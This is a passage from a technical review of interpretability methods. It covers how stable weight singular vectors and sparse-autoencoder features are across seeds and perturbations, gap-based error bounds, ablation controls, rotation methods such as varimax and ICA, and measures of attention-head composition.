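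Dar and colleagues tested the approach on MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models trained from different seeds. For two models at a time, they projected the weight vectors of every layer to the vocabulary, computed the correlation between each vector of one model and each vector of the other, and averaged the absolute correlations for every pair of layers. They then looked for the one-to-one pairing of layers with the highest total of these averages. For every type of weight, layers tended to pair with the same-numbered layer in the other model. Without the projection, the pairing looked random, as expected for models that share no coordinates.

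This is good evidence that vocabulary coordinates make models trained from different seeds comparable, but it doesn't show that individual directions match. One shared vocabulary direction could produce the same result. If the vectors of layer i lie along it with average strength aᵢ in one model and bᵢ in the other, the average correlation between layers i and j is roughly aᵢbⱼ. When the strength rises or falls with depth in the same way in both models, pairing each layer with its counterpart gives the highest total correlation, even if the layers have nothing else in common.

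Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to translate activations from GPT-2 medium into inputs for the last layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Three of eleven attempts reached roughly 70 per cent accuracy, and the others did no better than chance (50 per cent). This translation seems to lose much of what a stream vector contains.

Some differences between seeds are real, and no choice of coordinates should remove them. *Context Staircase* (2026) compares small models trained on addition and modular addition using the cosines between each model's token embeddings, which rotation does not change. Across ten seeds, the number embeddings formed visibly different patterns, and the dominant frequency varied.

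### Dictionary features that do not reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, avoided the problem of coordinates by keeping the language model fixed. They trained 96 SAEs on the activations of layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which only 64 could be active at a time. The SAEs saw the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the other SAE. They called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the other SAEs and stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent.

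In this setting, 8 to 10 per cent of the features were unstable and 45 to 52 per cent stable, with slightly different figures in two of their tables. The shares varied widely between models, layers and dictionary sizes:

| Model and layer | Unstable / stable, 16,384 features | Unstable / stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% / 44.7% | 5.1% / 43.2% |
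| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

With longer training, the share of unstable features in the main setting levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often. An automatic labelling method described many unstable features as responding to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. But the same method gave high scores to features of SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, where hardly any feature was stable, so a convincing label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

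Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features of different SAEs at least span the same subspace. They took the top r singular directions of one SAE's unstable features and measured what share of the squared length of another SAE's unstable features lay in the span of these directions. This share was close to what the second SAE's own top r directions captured.

The unstable features occupy a large subspace, however, with an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions (59 to 65 per cent). A random subspace of that size would capture the same percentage of the squared length by chance, so the agreement is informative mainly at small r. Some of the agreement may also come from the activations, which are the same for every SAE and lie more along some directions than others.

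In a second test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish unstable features from the others by direction alone. It worked almost as well on a different SAE as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.67 to 0.73. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. So unstable features tend to lie in a particular region of the activation space, and that region is similar across SAEs.

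They propose that the SAEs choose different bases for the same low-dimensional subspaces, and illustrate this with artificial data containing 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different bases of the plane can't be the whole explanation. The threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, allows an angle of nearly 46 degrees, so if each SAE had 20 randomly placed directions in the plane, almost every one would have a match by chance. Therefore, either most of the learned directions pointed out of the plane, or very few lay in it.

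Even if the explanation is right for real models, it describes a different mechanism from the mixing of singular vectors. Dictionary features aren't orthogonal, far outnumber the dimensions, and have no singular values whose gaps could be small. Training from different seeds may simply reach different solutions that reconstruct the activations about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises from a choice of basis. The study is a useful precedent for comparing subspaces as well as single directions, but it doesn't measure the stability of weight matrices.

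### Weight matrices from different runs

Direct comparisons of weight singular vectors between independently trained models are scarce. The closest is in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis by David Yunis. Yunis trained a network up to some point, then continued from there in two separate branches, and compared the final matrices by the score

|uᵢᵀûᵢ| · |vᵢᵀv̂ᵢ|

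for the first 100 singular vectors. If the split came late enough, the branches shared a small number of top singular vectors. These were also the branches that showed linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss does not rise along the straight line between their weights. When Yunis added random perturbations to the weights during training, both the connectivity and the shared vectors disappeared.

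Branches that split from different initial runs showed neither, even when they split at the same time and then saw the same data in the same order. Yunis concludes that the top directions depend on the initialisation and not only on the architecture and the data. This is true of the raw vectors, but the comparison did not align the neurons, so it would have given the same result for two networks that compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. According to the thesis, Ito and colleagues (2024) found that matching the neurons of separately trained networks also aligns their top singular vectors. This suggests that at least part of the disagreement came from the order of the neurons.

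Agreement between branches that start from the same weights is easier to interpret because the branches share coordinates, as two fine-tuned versions of one model do. The score is still strict. It falls to 0.5 if the left and right singular vectors both rotate by 45 degrees, and to zero if two pairs of singular vectors swap ranks. The near-zero scores of the lower-ranked vectors may therefore come from mixing among vectors with close singular values.

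Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture converge to shared weight subspaces regardless of initialisation. They examined more than 1,200 models, but many had a common origin. The 500 LoRA adapters all modify one Mistral-7B model, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B. Shared subspaces within these groups are weak evidence that models trained from different seeds would share them too.

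The more relevant evidence comes from nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets. Projecting their weights onto a shared subspace lowered mean accuracy only from 81.00 to 77.91 per cent. This is less surprising if the subspace is large, because one that fills nearly the whole space would preserve any network's accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues also use the Davis–Kahan theorem, but only to show how well one could estimate a shared subspace if it existed and had a spectral gap. They say this doesn't prove universality.

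*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses principal angles to compare subspaces across independent initialisations and finds them much more similar than expected by chance. However, these subspaces lie in the space of all the network's parameters and consist of directions in which a small change to the initial weights stays almost the same size through training. Training changes the weights little along these directions, so their similarity is not evidence that models trained from different seeds learn the same features.

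*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides models for a better test. It adds nine training runs to the original one for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, giving ten seeds per size. The seeds differ in both initial weights and batches, and each run has 154 checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues compare the weights only through summary statistics, such as the average spectral norm and the mean and variance of the singular values. These can be compared without aligning the models, because rotations and reorderings leave singular values unchanged, but they contain no information about directions. The study also reports subspace angles, but only between classifiers trained on the activations at successive checkpoints of one run.

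By these statistics, most runs of the same size passed through similar phases at similar times, but their answers to multiple-choice questions differed more. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some differences between these models' weights would therefore probably remain even after a perfect alignment.

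## How to test a claim about a singular direction

Before interpreting a singular vector, an analyst can check how well the matrix determines it. The check needs only the singular values and the size of the weight change under which the interpretation should hold, such as the change caused by fine-tuning or by reordering the training data. For example, suppose a 6 × 6 matrix W has singular values 12, 8.1, 8.0, 7.9, 5 and 4.9, the expected update E has norm ‖E‖ = 0.3, and the third left singular vector, u₃, seems to promote colour words.

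### From gaps to blocks

The gaps between neighbouring singular values are 3.9, 0.1, 0.1, 2.9 and 0.1. The update moves each value by at most ‖E‖ = 0.3, so two neighbours can meet only if the gap between them is at most 2‖E‖ = 0.6. Putting a boundary wherever the gap is larger than that gives three blocks: 12 alone, the three values near 8, and the two near 5.

The blocks depend on both the matrix and the update. If ‖E‖ were 1.5, a gap would have to exceed 3 to separate two blocks, and the last five singular values would form a single block.

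The next step is to bound how far each block can turn. For the top k vectors with gap g below them, Wedin's theorem and Weyl's inequality give sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/(g − ‖E‖). This is 0.3/3.6 = 0.083 for the first vector and 0.3/2.6 = 0.115 for the first four together. The last two vectors span everything perpendicular to the first four, so their plane turns by the same angle as the first four. A vector in the middle block can leave it only by entering the new top direction or the new bottom plane. These are perpendicular, so for the middle block

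sin θ ≤ √(0.083² + 0.115²) ≈ 0.142

or 8.2°. The version of the theorem with π/2 would give 10.4°.

### Perturbing the matrix many times

These bounds assume the worst possible update, so they may be far too pessimistic. A simulation that adds many random matrices of the right norm to W, decomposes each sum, and records the angles gives a more typical figure. For a 6 × 6 matrix, independent normal entries with a standard deviation of 0.075 give a norm of about 0.3. For a matrix this small, the earlier formulas already give roughly the same angles as the simulation would.

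| Vectors compared | Gap to nearest value outside | Largest possible turn | Typical turn under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | 3.9 | 4.8° | 1.5° |
| Block of 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9 | 2.9 | 8.2° | 2° |
| Block of 5 and 4.9 | 2.9 | 6.6° | 2° |
| Vector for 5 alone | 0.1 | no bound | 29° |

In about one draw in six, the vector for 5 turns by more than 45°, so it ends up closer to the other vector of the pair. The three vectors near 8, including u₃, mix even more because each has more close neighbours.

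The result depends heavily on the kind of random matrix used. If the same six values were the only nonzero singular values of a 768 × 768 matrix, noise with norm 0.3 would have entries of about 0.005 and would typically turn u₃ by about 3°. An analyst who ran this simulation might conclude that u₃ is stable. But a real update with the same norm could act mainly on the singular directions where W has nonzero singular values, and the 6 × 6 case would then better predict how far u₃ turns.

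One way to get more realistic perturbations is to start from a real update E, compute F = UᵀEV, multiply the rows and columns of F by random signs, and transform the result back. This preserves the norm of the update and the size of every coupling between singular vectors.

If compute is available, it is better still to use the noise floor, which for weights is the disagreement between two copies of the model fine-tuned on different minibatches. The overlap between two blocks of k singular vectors in d dimensions should also be well above the chance level, k/d. For blocks of three, this is 0.5 in six dimensions but 0.004 in 768.

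Suppose that after the actual update u₃ has a same-index cosine of 0.6, while the block of three has an overlap of 0.998 with its old version, and the two copies agree equally well. The update has moved the block no further than noise would. If the left and right vectors also turned together, the 53° turn of u₃ does not indicate a change in function. An overlap below 0.98 would contradict the bound and suggest a mistake, such as comparing the wrong matrices. At this stage the analyst can treat the first vector as an individual direction, but can attribute the colour words only to the three-dimensional subspace.

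### Error bounds in LAPACK

The same reasoning applies to rounding errors in LAPACK, a standard linear algebra library. According to Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the LAPACK guide, the computed decomposition is nearly the exact decomposition of a slightly different matrix. The gap-based bounds therefore also apply to rounding errors, for both single vectors and blocks.

The routine described in Netlib's *SDISNA* returns the gap for each vector, which here is 3.9 for the first and 0.1 for the other five. It bounds the angle, in radians, by

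ε‖W‖/gap

where ε is the relative rounding error of the computer's arithmetic, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For u₃ the bound is about 0.000007 radians, so rounding inside the decomposition is not a concern.

With ‖E‖ in place of ε‖W‖, the formula is a quick check for any other perturbation. For the first vector it gives 0.3/3.9 radians, or 4.4°, slightly below the rigorous 4.8° because it leaves out the shrinking of the gap. For u₃ it gives 3 radians, which doesn't restrict the direction at all.

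Storing the weights at low precision also perturbs them. Rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 can change each entry by up to 0.4 per cent, which for this W allows a change with norm up to 0.08. That is more than half the gap around u₃, so the bounds can't guarantee that u₃ stays close to its original direction after rounding.

For an attention head, the list of singular values passed to SDISNA has to include the zero singular values of the low-rank product. Otherwise the routine will not include the gap between the smallest nonzero value and zero in its calculation.

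### North's rule of thumb

Climate scientists face the same problem with empirical orthogonal functions, the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix of measurements such as air pressure at many places. In 1982 North and colleagues published a rule for deciding when a finite record can separate two of these patterns. As Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, explain, an eigenvalue λ estimated from T independent observations has a standard error of about

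λ√(2/T)

If the error ranges of neighbouring eigenvalues overlap, the eigenvalues form an "effective multiplet", and a cutoff shouldn't fall inside it. The rule for blocks above is the same, with ‖E‖ as the error range. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, adds that such patterns should be treated as a coupled pair, not dismissed as meaningless.

North's rule covers only the eigenvalues, but Quadrelli and colleagues also estimate the error in the patterns. If γ is the smaller eigenvalue divided by the larger, the angle by which the two patterns mix has a standard deviation of about √(γ/T)/(1 − γ) radians. A pair that only just passes North's rule can therefore still mix by about 20°. Quadrelli and colleagues estimate that mixing with the second pattern causes an error of about 8° in the leading pattern of winter sea level pressure in the Northern Hemisphere.

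The sampling formula applies to the covariance of a model's activations, but not directly to a weight matrix, because a weight matrix isn't an estimate from a sample. Separating covariance eigenvalues of 8.1 and 8.0 would take about 52,000 independent observations. Tokens from the same text are correlated, so it would take more than 52,000 tokens. Quadrelli and colleagues make a similar correction when they count 168 months of weather as about 150 independent ones.

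### Removing a vector, a block and a random mixture

Stability tests show how well a matrix determines a direction. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on that direction in particular, one can remove it and compare the effect with that of removing other directions from the same block. Removing a unit vector r from the output of W means replacing W with

(I − rrᵀ)W

For r = u₃, this deletes exactly the term 8.0u₃v₃ᵀ. For a random unit vector r in the span of u₂, u₃ and u₄, the deleted part has a norm between 7.9 and 8.1. The two interventions are almost equally strong, so the random mixture is a well-matched control. Removing all three directions shows how much effect there is to explain.

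Suppose the model's preference for colour words depends on a single direction w in the block, and the matrix writes along w when a colour word is appropriate. Removing a direction r from the block then removes a share (wᵀr)² of the effect. If w is u₃, removing u₃ should do as much damage as removing the whole block, removing u₂ or u₄ should do none, and removing a random mixture of the three should do a third as much on average. If removing u₃ does no more damage than removing a typical mixture, the colour-word label applies to the block as a whole rather than to u₃ specifically.

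In such small blocks, however, beating random mixtures is weak evidence. About 5 per cent of random directions in a three-dimensional block would remove at least 90 per cent of the effect, and in a plane about 20 per cent would. Measuring how the effect varies with direction is more informative. If the effects are small enough to add up linearly, the average damage from removing r is rᵀMr, where r now stands for its three coordinates in the block and M is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix. M has six independent entries, so six suitably chosen directions suffice to estimate it. Its leading eigenvector is the direction whose removal does the most damage, and the analyst can measure the angle between that direction and u₃. If the leading eigenvalues of M are themselves close, the behaviour doesn't identify a single direction either.

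Removing directions one at a time can also miss redundancy. If either of two directions is enough to produce a colour word, removing only one has no effect, even though removing both has a large effect. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) addresses this for attention heads by testing all 31 non-empty subsets of a group of five. A block of three directions would need only seven tests.

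The colour-word test also needs an unrelated task, to check whether any damage is specific to the target task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five whole attention heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, using log-probabilities because accuracy can hide changes in confidence. Removing these heads did more damage than removing random heads or heads from the same layers (p = 0.001 for both comparisons). But the evidence that it damaged the target task more than arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

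*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) compares removing the singular values above the random-matrix range with removing a random selection from below it. This comparison can show that the outlying part of a matrix matters, but the control removes smaller singular values, so part of any difference may just reflect the size of the change to the matrix. The comparison also does not determine which basis is right within the outlying part.

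The masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained on GPT2-small can only keep or weaken fixed singular directions, so they can't select a mixture of two. Ahmad and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest allowing controlled changes to the directions. A simple version would be to rotate each block at random, retrain the masks, and check whether the model then needs more directions to do the task.

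### What could fix a basis inside a block

The singular values barely distinguish u₃ from its neighbours, so a preferred basis for their subspace has to come from other information. Varimax, a method from factor analysis, looks for a basis in which each direction has a few large entries and many small ones. Let L be a table with one row per token and one column per direction in the block, containing the score that each direction gives each token. Varimax chooses the rotation R that maximises the variance of the squared entries within each column of LR, summed over the columns. For example, suppose two directions score two tokens as follows:

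| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| "June" | 3 | 3 |
| "red" | 3 | −3 |

All the squared entries are 9, so their variance is zero. After a rotation by 45 degrees, "June" scores 4.24 and "red" scores 0 on one direction, and the scores are swapped on the other, up to sign. The squared entries in each column are now 18 and 0, which gives the largest variance any rotation can reach here. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) describes the criterion as making large entries larger and small ones smaller.

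Each row of L must correspond to something meaningful, such as a token or a neuron. The raw coordinates of the residual stream don't qualify, because rotating the stream changes them without changing what the model computes.

*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) shows when varimax recovers true underlying factors rather than just a tidy description of the data. The main condition is that the factors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Sparse factors meet this condition, and one can check it in the data. Independent normal factors with equal variance look the same after any rotation, so varimax can't recover them, and it needs far more data when the factors are close to normal. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sufficient sample size in which one term grows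 a hundredfold when the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, falls tenfold.

A varimax axis also needs its own evidence. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) points out that when a test finds a subspace predictive, the result applies to the subspace as a whole, not to each rotated axis within it. In one of its simulations, the second varimax axis predicted new data even though it had missed the planted direction.

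A basis can also be chosen using the model's activations. The first step is to compute v₂ᵀx, v₃ᵀx and v₄ᵀx for many tokens x, which gives the component of each x along each input direction of the block. Principal component analysis then rotates these coordinates to align with the directions of greatest variance, which are the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. *RoShift* (2026) derives a rotation of this kind for whole layers, to make language models more efficient. Applying the same rotation to the left and right vectors of the block gives a new basis that represents almost the same matrix. This method assumes that meaningful directions are uncorrelated and differ in variance. If the variances are 6, 2 and 1, the basis is well determined. If they are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the basis is again poorly determined, and North's rule can be used to work out how much data would be enough to separate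 the directions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then rotates towards directions whose distributions are least like a normal one. According to *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024), this finds axes such as "biology" and "stars" in word embeddings where principal components don't. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent and that at most one of them is normally distributed. Because of the rescaling, its directions may not be perpendicular in the original space, in which case they can't be a set of singular vectors. Standard ICA also returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, as *ICA Lens* (2026) acknowledges, so if four features share a three-dimensional block, it can't separate them all.

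*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that needs no activations. ROTATE turns a neuron's weight vector towards directions whose token scores have high kurtosis, which means that these directions affect a few tokens strongly and most others very little. Neurons that earlier work had identified as encoding a single concept had a median kurtosis at the 90th percentile of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

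When Avrahamy and colleagues removed one of the resulting directions from a neuron's output weights, the direction's top tokens became 87 to 90 per cent less frequent in text decoded from the neuron. Removing a different direction made those same tokens 14 to 24 per cent more frequent. The first result is partly expected, because the direction itself determines which tokens are counted, but the comparison shows that the directions are fairly separate.

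An analyst could apply the same method to singular vectors instead of neurons by searching the span of u₂, u₃ and u₄ for the direction with the highest kurtosis. This assumes that a real feature affects few tokens. The search should ignore tokens so rare in training that their extreme embeddings dominate the kurtosis, as ROTATE does. The result should also beat the maximum found in random three-dimensional subspaces, because a search over many directions always finds some maximum.

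An interpretable vector in a near-degenerate block may still be meaningful. The case for u₃ would be much stronger if a criterion chosen in advance picked out a direction close to it, if the same direction reappeared after small perturbations of W and with new data, and if removing it did more damage than removing other mixtures of the block's singular vectors.

The first vector needs support of this kind too, even though its singular value is well separated. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009) argue in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions* that individual eigenvectors of a covariance matrix generally have no physical meaning of their own, even when the matrix is known exactly. Their simplest example is a planet on an elliptical orbit. The first two eigenvectors lie along the long and short axes of the ellipse, and both are well determined, but a theory of motion along the long axis alone would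 explain the orbit poorly.

### Comparing whole attention heads

Some questions can be answered without choosing a basis. To find out which attention heads communicate, Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to, spanned by the columns of W_O, with the subspaces that later heads read from through W_Q, W_K and W_V. Their measure, the projection kernel, is 64 times the subspace overlap.

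Mixing among a head's 64 directions doesn't affect this measure, so an update E to one of these weight matrices changes it only by moving the subspace they span. If the matrix keeps its rank of 64, the sine of the largest angle between the old and new subspaces is at most ‖E‖ divided by the original matrix's smallest nonzero singular value.

The older composition score of Elhage and colleagues divides the Frobenius norm of the product of two heads' matrices by the product of the matrices' own Frobenius norms. Like the projection kernel, it doesn't depend on a choice of basis, but it gives more weight to directions with large singular values. The projection kernel counts all 64 directions equally, including any that the head hardly uses.

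In a two-layer model without MLPs, the kernel was high for just two pairs of heads. Each pair consisted of a head that attends to the previous token and the strongest induction head, which continues repeated sequences. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs, and it was also high for several others. In GPT2-small, the kernel recovered known links in the circuit for indirect object identification, such as those from head 10 of layer 8 to several heads that copy names.

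Yamagiwa and colleagues then ranked all pairs of heads in different layers and checked whether the top pairs contained heads that matter for this task. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. In GPT2-small, 36 of the 144 heads count as relevant, so a random ranking would score about 0.25.

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score | Best other measure |
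|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.356 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

These averages hide the kernel's weakness on links from one head's output to another's value matrix in GPT2-small, where it scored 0.289 and a similarity based on Procrustes alignment scored 0.428. The evaluation also uses labels from a single task, so it may undervalue measures that detect other kinds of connection.

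The correlation between the kernel and the composition score is 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the two measures behave differently for high-scoring pairs, but selecting pairs that score high on at least one measure is enough to lower the correlation.

Head 7 of layer 4 in GPT2-small also had high kernel scores with many earlier and later heads. In its attention pattern, each token attends almost entirely to itself, so the head passes on information from the same position. The residual stream already carries that information forward, and Yamagiwa and colleagues do not determine what the head adds.
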